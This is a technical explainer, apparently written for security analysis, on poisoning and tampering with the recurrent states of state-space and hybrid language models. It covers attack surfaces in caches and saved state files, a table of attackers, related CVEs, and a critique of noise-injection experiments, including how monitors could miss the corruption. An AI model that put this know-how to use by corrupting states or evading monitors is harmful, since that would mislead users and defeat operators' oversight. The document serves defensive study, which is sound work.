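# Poisoned and Injected Recurrent States in State-Space Language Models

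## What is a recurrent state, and why does control of it matter?

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and at each position computes a probability for every possible next token. Those probabilities depend on the earlier text, so the model needs some record of it. Transformers, the most widespread design, store a separate entry for every earlier token. Recurrent language models instead keep a fixed-size set of numbers, called the recurrent state, and update it at each token. A state-space model (SSM), such as Mamba, the best-known example, updates its recurrent state by a linear rule, and several newer layer designs do much the same under other names. Most large models that now contain such layers are hybrid models, which combine recurrent layers with the attention layers of a transformer.

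A recurrent layer keeps nothing of the text except its state, so anyone who corrupts the state corrupts the model's record of what it has read. In *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) describe short texts that make a recurrent model lose information it read earlier. They call this a Hidden State Poisoning Attack (HiSPA), and the attack text its trigger. In a stored-state attack, an attacker who can reach a saved copy of the state instead alters or replaces it directly, without using any text.

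### Reading one token at a time

Take a memory that consists of a single number, h. Each token arrives as a number x, and the memory changes by the rule

hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜxₜ

The multiplier aₜ, called the transition factor, sets how much of the old value is kept, from nearly all of it when aₜ is near 1 to almost none when aₜ is near 0, while bₜ sets how much of the new token is added. If h starts at zero, its value after three tokens is a₃a₂b₁x₁ + a₃b₂x₂ + b₃x₃. Each token's contribution is scaled down by every later transition factor, so a single factor close to zero removes nearly everything that earlier tokens contributed. Later factors can't restore it because they only multiply what remains.

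Earlier SSMs applied the same a and b to every token. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) made both depend on the token, which they call selection. On a synthetic task that requires copying relevant tokens scattered at random among irrelevant ones, a plain network with fixed a and b reached 18.3% accuracy, and the same network with a selective layer reached 97.0%.

A Mamba layer receives a vector of D numbers for each token, one per channel, and keeps N numbers of state for every channel, so D × N in all. Each of these follows the rule above, with

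aₜ = exp(ΔₜA)

bₜ = Bₜ(aₜ − 1)/A

and the readout for the channel is yₜ = Cₜhₜ, a weighted sum over its N state numbers. A is a negative constant that the model learns in training. Δₜ is the step size, which the layer computes afresh for each token: a linear map, then the softplus function log(1 + eᶻ), whose output is always positive. A positive step size times a negative constant gives a negative exponent, so the transition factor always lies between 0 and 1. Bₜ and Cₜ also depend on the token, and they set what enters the state and what comes out of it.

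For a channel with one state number, A = −1 and B = 1, Gu and Dao prove that the update is hₜ = (1 − gₜ)hₜ₋₁ + gₜxₜ, where gₜ lies between 0 and 1 and is the gate of older recurrent networks. With a step size of 0.01, the transition factor is exp(−0.01), so the channel keeps 99.0% of the old value and gives the new input a weight of 1.0%. With a step size of 2, the factor is exp(−2), so the channel keeps 13.5% and gives the new input a weight of 86.5%. The channel retains 37% of the original value after 100 tokens at a step size of 0.01, but only 0.25% after three tokens at a step size of 2.

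Mamba models start out with long memories. Gu and Dao initialise the step-size parameter between 0.001 and 0.1, which in this channel corresponds to transition factors of about 0.999 down to 0.90. They also give the N numbers in a channel different initial constants (−1, −2, −3 and so on), so some fade faster than others at the same step size. At a step size of 0.01, the first number keeps 99.0% of its value per token and the tenth keeps 90.5%. A large enough step size clears all of them. Gu and Dao consider this an advantage because a model can reset its state between unrelated documents. A HiSPA exploits the same ability with text that forces small transition factors.

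The step size depends on the layer's current input, not on the layer's own state. In older gated networks, the old state also influenced what to forget. Dropping that dependence made fast parallel training possible, as Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024) explain in *Gated Delta Networks*. A fairly direct inference from the equations, and one that matters for security, is that the importance of a stored fact cannot itself affect whether the layer keeps it. This is less strict in upper layers, because their input already reflects what the lower layers have stored.

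Each layer keeps its own recurrent state and carries it from one token to the next, unlike layer activations, which are the vectors that pass from layer to layer for each token. The two are easy to confuse, partly because much of the Mamba literature, including Le Mercier et al., calls the recurrent state the "hidden state", a name that writers on transformers often give to layer activations.

### From separate numbers to a matrix

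Mamba-2, introduced by Dao and Gu (2024) in *Transformers are SSMs*, simplifies the transition. It groups a layer's channels into heads, typically of 64 or 128 channels each, and gives all the state numbers in a head one shared transition factor per token, αₜ. This makes the layer slightly less flexible but much faster to train, so its state can be eight or more times as large as Mamba's.

With one factor per head it is convenient to write the head's state as a matrix S:

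Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

oₜ = Sₜqₜ

The layer derives three vectors from each token: a value v to store, a key k that serves as the address to store it under, and a query q that serves as the address to read from. If k has unit length, multiplying the matrix vkᵀ by k gives v, and multiplying it by any vector at right angles to k gives zero. Each token adds one such matrix to the state, so all the associations are summed in the same set of numbers. Reading with a query that matches one key therefore returns that key's value plus interference from every other stored key that is not at right angles to it.

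Mamba-2 has no way to forget one association without fading all the others equally, as Yang and colleagues point out. Their own design, Gated DeltaNet, adds an edit at a single address:

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

Here αₜ is the decay gate, as before. The bracket is the erase term, which removes a fraction βₜ of what the state holds under the key kₜ. The last part is the write term, which adds the new value scaled by βₜ. For a key of unit length, a read at kₜ just after the update returns αₜ(1 − βₜ)Sₜ₋₁kₜ + βₜvₜ. When βₜ = 1, the new value fully replaces the old one, whatever the value of αₜ. Content stored in directions orthogonal to kₜ is affected only by the decay. Content can therefore disappear from a Gated DeltaNet state all at once, when αₜ falls towards zero, or one key at a time, while αₜ stays close to 1.

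Moonshot AI's Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) refines the decay gate by giving each channel of the key its own factor, instead of using one αₜ for the head. Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, compare these rules with two more recent ones. Mamba-3 still decays the state and adds to it, but it adds a contribution from the previous token as well as the current one. Gated DeltaNet-2 uses separate gates for erasing and writing, whereas Gated DeltaNet and KDA use βₜ for both. In all of these rules, the layer uses its input to compute a linear map, applies that map to the old state, and then adds a new term.

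### Which current models have recurrent layers

Some of the largest open-weight models now use recurrent layers. AI21's Jamba family is based on the original Mamba layer, which makes up seven of every eight blocks by Le Mercier and colleagues' count. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a family of models built mostly from Mamba-2 layers and mixture-of-experts layers (which send each token through only some of their parameters), with a few attention layers in between. The largest of these models, which *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) introduced in June, has 550 billion parameters and a context length of a million tokens.

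Alibaba's Qwen models use Gated DeltaNet. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka lists Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 as typical examples, usually with three Gated DeltaNet layers for each full-attention layer. Documentation from the cloud provider Vultr shows that the newer Qwen3.8 generation keeps this design in both a 27-billion-parameter model and the larger Flash-Next. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, 36 of Flash-Next's 48 layers are Gated DeltaNet and the other 12 use sparse attention.

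The largest model of all, Moonshot's Kimi K3, uses KDA and has 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot released its weights in July 2026 and those of K3.1 Pro on November 4. Raschka reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that each model has 69 KDA layers out of 93, and that GLM-5.3-Flash also uses KDA. All of these models are hybrids. The purely recurrent language model in Le Mercier and colleagues' experiments, Mamba-2.8b, is a far smaller research model, and that gap affects how far results from it carry over to the larger hybrids.

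### How large a state is

A state's size depends on its shape and the precision of its values. With 32 heads per layer and a 128 by 128 matrix in each head, one layer holds 32 × 128 × 128 = 524,288 values. At 16 bits per value that is 1 MiB, so a model with 24 such layers has a state of 24 MiB. Storing the values at 32 bits doubles these sizes. SemiAnalysis' glossary entry *Recurrent state* describes engines that compute at 32 bits but store at 16 to halve the state's size.

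The size of the recurrent state varies widely across real models. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) compares Kimi K3, which has 69 KDA layers with 96 heads each, to a smaller model, which has 20 layers with 32 heads each. In both models, each head's state is a 128-by-128 matrix. At 16 bits per value, the full state works out to 207 MiB for Kimi K3 and 20 MiB for the smaller model.

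Mamba-type layers also keep a small buffer of recent inputs between tokens. They need it because, before the state update, a short convolution blends each token's input with those of the few tokens before it. *Gated Delta Networks* places such convolutions on the query, key and value paths. Each KDA layer in Kimi K3 accordingly keeps three small fixed-size caches beside its matrices, as the blogger codepointer notes in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. New inputs soon push old ones out of the buffer, so it cannot hold a long memory by itself, but a saved copy of the state is incomplete without it.

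### The state compared with the KV cache

An attention layer, by contrast, computes a key and a value for every token and appends them to a growing store, the KV cache. When a new token arrives, the layer compares its query with the stored keys and returns a weighted mix of the stored values. Adding new entries does not require removing or overwriting earlier ones. According to Gu and Dao, attention is both effective and inefficient because it does not compress the context at all.

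The small hybrid Qwen3.5-4B illustrates the difference in size. According to APXML, a third-party model directory, it has 24 Gated DeltaNet layers and 8 attention layers, and each attention layer has four key-value heads of 256 dimensions. Every token therefore adds 8 × 2 × 4 × 256 = 16,384 numbers to the KV cache, or 32 KiB at 16 bits. The 24 MiB state from the example above takes as much room as the cache for 768 tokens. At the model's listed context length of 262,000 tokens, the cache would reach about 8 GiB, while the recurrent state would still be 24 MiB.

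Compressing earlier tokens into a recurrent state can lose information. An attention layer can retrieve token 500 at token 5,000 even if it made no use of it at token 501. A recurrent layer processes each token once, and it cannot later recover anything it did not write into the state or has since erased from it. The state also has a hard capacity limit. A head with 128-dimensional keys can hold at most 128 associations without interference, because a 128-dimensional space has at most 128 mutually perpendicular directions.

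Yang and colleagues measured how much models with 1.3 billion parameters forget by hiding one fact in filler text and testing recall. In the easiest version, Mamba-2 scored 98.8% with a context of 2,000 tokens and 30.4% with 8,000, while Gated DeltaNet scored 91.8% at the longer length. When the filler was ordinary prose and the fact was a number, Gated DeltaNet also fell, to 29.6% at 8,000 tokens. Recurrent models of this size therefore forget a good deal even without an attacker, and an experiment on poisoning has to show a loss beyond that baseline.

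A KV cache is also easier to read than a recurrent state. Each cache entry belongs to one token, so someone can find the entry for a suspicious word and delete it. The numbers in a recurrent state are sums over the whole text, so no part of the matrix belongs to a particular sentence.

### Why the state stands in for the past

After a purely recurrent model has read t tokens, let Z be the recurrent states of all its layers together with their convolution buffers. The model uses only its weights, Z and the next token to produce a prediction and an updated Z. It repeats this for each later token, so everything it outputs from then on depends only on the weights, Z and the later tokens. The first t tokens affect those outputs only through Z. If two different documents led to the same Z, the model would respond identically to the same later tokens.

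Whoever sets the state determines what the model continues from as its past input. A Mamba model begins with its state at zero, and *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) defines Gated DeltaNet layers that also begin from a fixed value. If someone restores that starting value in the middle of a conversation, with empty buffers, the model continues as though it had read nothing. If they insert a state produced by another document, the model continues as though it had read that document, even if none of it appears in the conversation log. These claims follow from the equations, so they need no experiment.

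In a stored-state attack, an attacker with direct access also has more states to choose from than in a HiSPA, which can reach only the states that some text produces. A 24 MiB state is about 201 million bits, while a text of 262,000 tokens, from a vocabulary of 248,000 (APXML's figure for Qwen3.5-4B), amounts to fewer than 5 million bits. There are therefore vastly more possible states than possible texts of that length, and nearly all of the states are ones that no such text could produce. Most of these are surely useless, and a model that received one might output only gibberish.

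Controlling the recurrent state still gives less power than controlling the model, because the weights and any safety training in them are unchanged and later tokens still have an effect. An alteration to the state also fades, as other content does, at a rate that depends on which channels hold it. For Kimi-Linear-48B-A3B, the 48-billion-parameter predecessor of Kimi K3, *Systolic Linear Attention* (2026) estimates that the median channel has a decay time of about one token, while one channel in a hundred has a decay time above 3,300 tokens. A change spread evenly over the state would therefore mostly vanish within a few tokens, but a change in the slow channels could last for thousands of tokens unless the erase term removed it first. These predictions about altered states are inferred from decay times estimated for the undisturbed model.

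Hybrid models also keep a KV cache, so their later output depends on the weights, the later tokens, Z and the cache. An attacker who changes only the recurrent state leaves the attention layers with the original keys and values for every earlier token. Le Mercier and colleagues expected this to weaken the effect of a HiSPA, because attention may recover information that the recurrent layers have overwritten. To replace the past of a hybrid model completely, an attacker would have to replace both the recurrent state and the KV cache, and keep them consistent with each other. This is a real obstacle for an attacker who can reach only one of them, but a smaller obstacle where a serving system saves them together.

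The protection is incomplete because of how the layers are connected. An attention layer computes its keys and values from layer activations, and in a hybrid most of those activations have already passed through lower recurrent layers. Cache entries made before the corruption stay clean, but the corrupted state influences the entries for later tokens. Some designs also use the recurrent layers to track word order. The developers of the serving software SGLang explain that Kimi K3's attention layers have no position encoding and that the model gets word order implicitly from the KDA recurrence. An attacker who disturbed only the recurrent state of such a model would leave every earlier token in the KV cache but might still damage the information about their order.

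## Where are recurrent states saved and shared, and who could alter them?

A model overwrites its recurrent state at every token, but software saves copies because loading a state is much faster than processing a long text again. It stores these copies in session files on personal computers, published state files, the prefix caches of large serving systems and stores that several machines share. A stored-state attacker needs to write to only one of these places.

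### Saved sessions on a local machine

llama.cpp is an open-source program for running language models on personal computers and small servers. Its server component, llama-server, handles several conversations at once and gives each a slot in memory. With llama.cpp's *save and restore kv cache for single seq id*, the developers added commands that write a slot to disk and load it again later. The commands work only if the operator has named a directory for the files, and they can't reach outside it. A later change, *session saving and reloading for hybrid models*, added the recurrent state to what the program saves.

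Each file carries a format marker and a version number, which let the program reject a file it can't parse but don't show who wrote the file or whether someone has since changed its numbers. A file can also be restored into a different slot from the one it was saved from. *Tutorial: KV cache reuse with llama-server* shows how to save slot 0 and restore it into slot 1. The same guide repeats a warning from the server's documentation that the feature could be a security risk on production systems, and recommends using it only where necessary, on secure or isolated machines.

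The files can be stored away from the computer that made them. The storage vendor MinIO offers an external store for llama-server's saved data, including for deployments that serve many customers. Its documentation, *llama.cpp + MemKV*, describes the default format as one opaque blob per session.

Programs built on llama.cpp also keep states. llama-cpp-python, a Python wrapper for it, can load a saved state. docs.rs' *rig-llama-cpp 0.1.4* documents a Rust counterpart that takes snapshots of the recurrent state during a conversation. It needs these snapshots for hybrid models, where it can't return to an earlier point just by trimming the end of a stored conversation.

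### State files that people publish

Users of RWKV, a family of purely recurrent language models, can train a starting state and save it in a file separate from the model's weights. RWKV's *State Tuning Tutorial* compares this training to a very thorough form of prompt tuning. It recommends loading the file separately, in programs such as RWKV Runner and Ai00, rather than merging it into the model. A state works only with the exact base model it was trained on, but anyone who has that model can use it, and the tutorial presents such sharing as an advantage.

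*RWKV States*, on Hugging Face, is one public collection of saved states. Its author tuned them on a dataset for retrieval-augmented generation (answering questions with the help of retrieved documents). The files have a one-line description, and the site doesn't track how often people download them. Users choose to load these states, so a dishonest publisher could distribute a poisoned one without breaking into any system.

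### Why a prefix cache needs checkpoints

Many requests to a serving system begin with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions or the conversation so far. A prefix cache stores what the model computed for that text, so the system doesn't have to recompute it for the next request that begins the same way. This is easy with a transformer. If the system has the KV cache of a 10,000-token conversation and a new request shares only the first 6,000 tokens, the system reuses the first 6,000 entries and ignores the rest.

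The recurrent state after 10,000 tokens is of no use to that request, because the last 4,000 tokens are mixed into it. In principle one could run the updates backwards: the single-number rule from the previous section reverses to

hₜ₋₁ = (hₜ − bₜxₜ)/aₜ

However, each division by a small transition factor magnifies rounding errors. At a step size of 2, where the factor is exp(−2), ten backward steps multiply an error by e²⁰, or about 485 million. In Gated DeltaNet, when βₜ = 1 and the key has unit length, the update deletes everything the state held under that key, and no calculation can recover it. A system that needs the state at token 6,000 therefore has to save a copy, or checkpoint, as the model passes that token.

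Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) worked out in *Marconi* which checkpoints are worth keeping. A layer's recurrent state is typically 10 to 100 times as large as one token's KV entries, so saving it often takes a lot of memory. With a checkpoint every 16 tokens, a single 10,000-token sequence takes up 17.4 GB in a hybrid with 7 billion parameters, 3.3 times as much as in a transformer of the same size. In a test with a checkpoint every 32 tokens, later requests reused 25.0% of the KV blocks but only 0.4% of the recurrent states.

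Marconi therefore keeps at most two states per sequence. One is the state after the last generated token, where a conversation usually resumes. The other is the state at the point where a new request diverges from an earlier one, because an opening shared by two requests will probably appear again. Marconi detects the shared opening the second time it appears and can reuse the state from the third time on. For models that process a prompt in chunks, it saves the state at the last chunk boundary before the target position. With 32-token chunks and a target of token 80, it would save the state at token 64. For other models, it processes the prompt in two passes, split exactly at the target, and copies the state between them.

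Pan and colleagues compared Marconi with vLLM, an open-source serving engine, which they had extended to save a state for every block of tokens. Marconi raised the share of input tokens that came from the cache by average factors of 4.5, 7.3 and 34.4 on three workloads. They were studying speed, but Marconi's caching policy also matters for security. Marconi keeps checkpoints that many requests are likely to start from, so a corrupted checkpoint would enter every request with that opening until the system discarded it.

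vLLM and SGLang can now both cache prefixes for hybrid models, which neither could do when Pan and colleagues wrote. vLLM used to keep a single block for the current state of a Mamba-2 model and overwrite it in place. Its newer design also stores states at block boundaries and resumes from them when a request matches. SGLang arranges stored prompts in a radix tree, where prompts with the same opening share a branch and split at the first token that differs. According to PyTorch, SGLang must remove KV entries from the tips of the branches inwards, but it can remove a recurrent state from any point in the tree. This is because a later KV entry is useless without all the earlier ones, while a recurrent state can be used without the earlier states.

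LMSYS's *Unified Radix Cache* (2026), a design document from the organisation behind SGLang, describes the engine's current matching rules. The engine follows the branch that matches the new prompt and checks at each node whether every kind of stored data the model needs is usable there. In one example, the tokens match as far as the fourth node, but the engine resumes from the second, the deepest one that passes every check. It then copies the checkpoint into private memory for the request before the model changes anything. This keeps the cache correct and prevents one user's later text from altering the checkpoint that others will load.

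All these checks concern tokens and positions. The published procedure doesn't test whether the numbers in a checkpoint at the right node match what those tokens would produce. All sessions share one tree, and closing a session doesn't immediately delete its entries, so an altered checkpoint could outlast the conversation that created it.

### Copies outside the GPU

GPU memory fills up quickly, so SGLang can move checkpoints to the host computer's main memory and then to an external store. LMSYS tested this on Inkling-Small, a hybrid model, with 64 clients that each held 30 rounds of conversation. The system handled 67,100 input tokens per second, including cached tokens, with a 500 GiB external store, compared with 21,100 using only GPU and host memory. Operators therefore have a strong reason to store states where more programs, and probably more people, can reach them.

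States also travel between machines during a single request. Large services often use one group of GPUs to read prompts and another to write answers. *Disaggregated Serving for Hybrid SSM Models in vLLM* (Lucchesi and Hu, 2026) describes how the GPUs that write answers pull both the KV cache and the recurrent state directly from the memory of the GPUs that read the prompt. SGLang also transfers the KV cache, the recurrent state and the convolution buffers. LMCache, a caching layer used with vLLM, lists support for the Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8 series, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash in its *Hybrid Attention Models* documentation.

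Systems like these handle the recurrent state and the KV cache together, so the same access may let an attacker replace both.

### Why nobody can read a state like a note

AI assistants can also keep their memory as text, in notes or a conversation log that the software puts back into the prompt. If someone inserts a false instruction into that text, a person can read it, compare it with an earlier version and delete the instruction. Software can also scan the text before the model processes it.

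None of this works for a recurrent state. Lucchesi and Hu note that it has no "tokens", only a fixed-size summary of the whole history, so the smallest unit their system transfers is a complete snapshot. In their example, the main part of one layer's snapshot is 32 × 64 × 128 = 262,144 numbers. LMCache handles the state as an "opaque page", which suits storage software that only has to move it. Someone comparing two snapshots could see that the numbers differ but not what the difference means, and most of the numbers change during a live conversation anyway. A tester can let the model continue from a state, but this reveals only how the model responds to the prompts the tester thought to try.

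Filters on incoming text also miss a change to a saved state, because restoring the state involves no incoming text. The conversation log doesn't show the change either, but the operator can check for it by running the logged tokens through the model again and comparing the result with the stored state. A user who downloads a trained RWKV state can't run this check, because the state came from training and there is no text that should reproduce it.

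### Who could write to a state

The table covers four kinds of attacker, and the access each one needs follows from these mechanisms. A fellow tenant is another customer of the same serving system, and an insider is anyone who can write to the storage, including an intruder who has obtained an employee's permissions.

| Attacker | What they can write | What they must know |
|---|---|---|
| Document author | Text that the model reads; the state changes only through the model's normal updates | That the model has recurrent layers, and a trigger that works on it |
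| Fellow tenant | Their own prompts, which create correctly computed checkpoints; another prompt's entry only through a software defect | The opening of the victim's prompt, and how the server labels cached entries |
| Publisher of a state file | Every number in the starting state of anyone who loads the file | The exact base model that users will load it into |
| Insider with storage access | Any saved state within reach, often with its KV cache | The storage format, for disruption; also the model and the right entry, for steering a chosen conversation |

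The document author needs the least access and has the least control. This row includes HiSPAs and ordinary prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Another tenant is in much the same position as long as the engine works correctly, because sharing a cache doesn't by itself let one customer write to another's checkpoint.

Publishers and insiders can write states that no text would produce. An insider who controls the model's weights or the text of its prompts gains little from this, since changing those would be simpler. The threat is more serious where many people or services can write to the cache but few can change the model, as might happen with an external store. Writing a state directly is also useful to an attacker who wants the prompt log to look clean.

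Poisoning of training data is a separate threat because it alters the weights, which affects everyone who uses the model, whatever state it starts from. Slutzky, Alexander and colleagues (2025) studied this threat in *The Implicit Bias of Structured State Space Models Can Be Poisoned with Clean Labels*, using a simple SSM that learns to imitate another. They proved that, under certain technical conditions, adding special examples to the training data can stop the SSM from generalising to longer sequences, even though the examples are correctly labelled. Loading a clean saved state would not repair such a model, but it does restore normal behaviour after state tampering, which leaves the weights unchanged. Trained RWKV states fall somewhere in between, because poisoned data could corrupt the state file without affecting the base model.

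### When software loses a state without an attacker

Ordinary bugs have already made models continue from the wrong state. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, the code for Qwen3.5 used the cached recurrent state only when the model processed one token at a time. When a program passed the model several tokens at once, the recurrent layers silently restarted from zero. Transformers' *Fix GDN linear attention multi-token cached forward* lists two situations where this happened: continuing a long prompt that the program had split into pieces, and speculative decoding, where the model checks several proposed tokens in a single pass.

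During speculative decoding, the output collapsed towards words that were frequent in the context. The contributors wrote a test that compares the model's output for a token processed alone with its output for the same token processed as the first of several. Before the fix, every element of the two outputs differed. Qwen3-Next had the same bug, and the code for OLMo's hybrid model had a related one that discarded the contents of the convolution buffer.

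This bug reset the recurrent state to zero but left the KV cache intact, which is one of the conditions an attacker might want. In speculative decoding, the attention layers did not make up for the lost state. This only hints at how a hybrid model would respond to tampering, because the contributors were fixing code and did not measure how much of the earlier text the model could still recall.

llama-cpp-python had a different fault, which allthatido (2026), in *preserve recurrent/hybrid model state when the full prompt is already cached*, traced to an off-by-one comparison. When the whole prompt was already in the cache, the program compared its N stored tokens with only the first N − 1 tokens of the prompt. The match always came out one token short, so the program reset the state. For MiniCPM-V 4.6, a model that accepts images, it had already processed the picture into that state. The reset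 wiped the picture out, and the model reported a blank image.

The project's maintainer, abetlen, explained why the obvious repair was not enough. A saved state doesn't include the model's scores for the next token, so after loading one, the program used to step back one token and recompute those scores. A transformer can do this at any time, but a recurrent model can't. The version that abetlen merged on June 22, 2026 keeps a flag that records whether the loaded text still needs evaluating. As in the Transformers case, the program had recorded the right tokens but was using the wrong state.

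### Advisories on cached and restored state

Versions of vLLM before 0.7.2 also had a flaw that an attacker could exploit. vLLM finds stored prefixes by their hash, a number computed from the content, and these versions used Python's built-in hash function. Python 3.12 made one input to that function predictable. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-25183 Detail*, a February 2025 entry in the US government's vulnerability database, someone who knew a prompt in use could deliberately fill the cache from a different prompt with the same hash. The server might then use that cache to answer a request containing the known prompt.

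Collisions are still possible after the fix, though much harder to predict. Corgea's *vLLM uses Python 3.12 built-in hash() which leads to predictable hash collisions* reprints the original advisory, which estimates one accidental collision per trillion requests for a cache of 50,000 messages. In MITRE's *CVE-2025-25183*, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists exploitation as "none". Since vLLM did not support prefix caching for hybrid models in late 2024, the flaw probably affected only KV caches. A collision in a cache of recurrent checkpoints would make a model continue from the state of another text.

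Two advisories dated August 6, 2026 describe flaws in how llama.cpp restores saved slots. OSV's *CVE-2026-43630* (2026) covers the code that restores recurrent states, where a malformed file can make the program read past the end of an array and leak memory contents into the server's log. This flaw affects builds from b4882 until the fix in b8487. NVD's *CVE-2026-43629 Detail* (2026) covers a more serious flaw in the code that restores the KV cache, which affects builds b4882 through b9058. A malformed file can overwrite memory, which could corrupt the model's weights or let the attacker run code. VulnCheck's *llama.cpp b4882–b9058 Buffer Overflow in KV Cache State Restore* rates this second flaw critical, at 9.2 out of 10. Neither NVD nor VulnCheck lists a fixed build for it.

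*Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, 2026) reports ten flaws in llama.cpp, including both of these. Tokarev and Itach write that they could not complete the disclosure process with the project's maintainers. Five of the ten flaws were still open in a build they checked on June 1.

An attacker needs write access to the directory of saved slots to exploit either flaw, and a stored-state attack requires only that same access. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43630* rates the recurrent-state flaw as having no effect on integrity, which is fair for the bug itself, but someone with this access could also save altered numbers in a correctly formatted file. Fixing the bugs would not stop this, because the program would still accept a correctly formatted file. eSecurity Planet's *DEF CON 34* advises against restoring state from untrusted sources until developers have resolved the memory-safety flaws.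 For recurrent states, this advice should still apply after the fixes. Red Hat's recommendation to restrict who can write to the directory works against both malformed and altered files.

None of these advisories, papers or design documents reports a real-world attack on a recurrent model's stored state. Such an attack could go unrecognised, because the token record would look normal and a victim might mistake the odd behaviour for a bug like the ones in Transformers and llama-cpp-python.

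## What happens when a stored state is corrupted directly?

The most direct evidence comes from Chtourou's blog post *Hidden in Plain State* (March 31, 2026). Chtourou ran Qwen3.5-4B, a small hybrid model, on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and then added random noise to its recurrent state. Without the noise, the model went on to describe Paris and the tower. After the noise was added, it wrote "Paris" followed by a question about how many types of cake the reader could make.

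This is unreviewed work by one author. Chtourou planned the post as the first of three parts and promised the second for the following week. On May 12, Chtourou's list of articles showed a newer post on another subject but neither follow-up, and neither seems to have appeared since. The missing parts were meant to cover the versions with 9 and 27 billion parameters, so no published experiment supports the claim that larger models are easier to disrupt through their state.

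### The experiments on Qwen3.5-4B

Chtourou used ten prompts, including factual text, code, Chinese, nonsense and repeated words. The model always chose the most probable next token (greedy decoding). The first runs used weights compressed to 4 bits to fit a small graphics card, and Chtourou later repeated the main tests at 16 bits. Chtourou set the amount of noise as a fraction of the length of whatever it disturbed, so at 1%, a vector of length 12 received random noise of length 0.12. To measure the damage, Chtourou compared the layer activations of clean and disturbed runs by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

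Some experiments added noise to the layer activations. On the nonsense prompt, which was the worst case, 0.1% noise at layer 0 (a Gated DeltaNet layer) lowered the similarity at the last layer to 0.987, and 1% lowered it to 0.435. The same amounts at layer 3, the first attention layer, lowered it to 0.997 and 0.652. The post's text has different figures for 1% noise, 0.504 and 0.800, with no prompt specified. With 1% noise at layer 0, the model printed strings of repeated characters or words. With 1% noise at layer 3, it wrote a readable but false continuation about a tax on buildings, and it continued a repetitive prompt exactly as it had without noise.

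Chtourou also tested whether Qwen3.5's attention layers repair errors from the recurrent layers below them. They mostly did not. With noise added at layer 9, the similarity was 0.538 at layer 10 and 0.519, 0.498 and 0.495 at attention layers 11, 15 and 19. It then rose to 0.742 at the last layer, which doesn't fit the post's statement that no attention layer reduced the corruption. If the noise has already reached every token's activations, an attention layer has no clean copy to read from.

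Noise in the recurrent state is a different case, because Chtourou added it after the model had read the whole prompt, when the KV cache already held clean entries for every token. The similarity at the last layer stayed at 1.0000 while the model read the prompt, and the drift towards cakes began only in the answer. In this example, an intact KV cache did not keep the model on topic. This is probably the most useful result in the post. Attention also didn't make up for the loss in the Transformers defect that dropped cached states.

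The failures also differed by layer. Noise in the state of layer 0 produced gibberish in several languages, noise at layer 9 changed the topic, and noise at layer 30 made the model lose its place in a sequence. Chtourou concludes that each layer's state stores a different aspect of the context and that an attacker could target one of them.

The evidence for that is thin. The post gives examples but doesn't report how many of the ten prompts drifted, or whether a second draw of noise at layer 9 would change the topic again. Its summary table lists layer 0 as the least effective place to add noise to the activations, but its figures show more damage there than at layer 3. Greedy decoding can also make a small disturbance look large. When two candidate tokens are almost tied, a tiny change can swap them, and all the later text follows from the other choice. In the cake example, the two answers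 first differ at the punctuation mark after "Paris". A control run with harmless rounding differences would have shown how often this happens without injected noise. Since the noise was random, these experiments also don't show that an attacker could choose the new topic.

### Was the damage invisible?

The post's central claim is that monitoring cannot detect corruption of the state, and its evidence is the similarity of 1.0000. But the similarity was 1 because Chtourou changed the state after the model had read the prompt. Each recurrent layer computes its outputs and final state together as the model reads, and the post itself explains that the later change could not affect those outputs. Any amount of noise would have given the same similarity, as would replacing the whole state with zeros. The word "Paris" was unaffected for the same reason, since the model computes the scores for the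 first new token while reading the prompt.

In the attack that the post describes, events happen in a different order. An attacker corrupts the state that a server has cached for a shared opening, and another customer's request then loads it. That customer's question is new text, which the model reads starting from the corrupted state. Hatamizadeh and colleagues give the outputs of a layer for a chunk of new tokens, under a rule that includes Gated DeltaNet as a special case. Slightly simplified, it is

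O = QS + A(U − YS)

Here S is the state at the start of the chunk (transposed relative to the earlier sections), and Q, A, U and Y depend only on the new tokens. If the loaded state is wrong by E, the outputs are wrong by (Q − AY)E. This error is zero only if none of the new tokens reads from the corrupted part of the state.

The damage should therefore appear in the layer activations while the model is still reading the second customer's question. It should appear even if the cache covers the entire prompt, because the engine still has to process at least one token to compute scores for the next one. This assumes that the engine loads the state correctly. An engine with the Transformers defect would discard the whole state, including the corruption.

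Chtourou also argues that CLASP, a detector that looks for poisoned text in a model's layer activations, would find no trace of the corruption, but the order of events undermines this argument too. A detector might still fail to recognise the damage, because a monitor on a live server usually has no clean run to compare with, as Chtourou had for each disturbed run.

The experiment matches services that read prompts on one group of machines and write answers on another. An attacker who altered the state in transit would leave the first group's activations clean, so a monitor watching only those machines would miss the attack. A monitor on the second group could still catch it. Chtourou didn't test this or any other serving system, and the post describes its shared-cache attack as theoretically possible.

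### What the erase term removes

Chtourou argues that Gated DeltaNet's erase term corrects errors only on the key side and so does not correct corruption in the value dimensions. According to the post, this leaves 67% of the state unprotected in the 9-billion-parameter model and 75% in the 27-billion-parameter model.

A small example shows why this is wrong. A state stores the value (2, 1) under the key k₁ = (1, 0) and the value (3, 5) under the key k₂ = (0, 1). An attacker adds 4 to the second dimension of both values, which is the kind of corruption that the post says the erase term can't reach. The model then writes the new value (7, 6) under k₁ at full strength (βₜ = 1), with no decay.

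| | Value under k₁ | Value under k₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Clean state | (2, 1) | (3, 5) |
| Corrupted state | (2, 5) | (3, 9) |
| Corrupted state after the write | (7, 6) | (3, 9) |
| Clean state after the same write | (7, 6) | (3, 5) |

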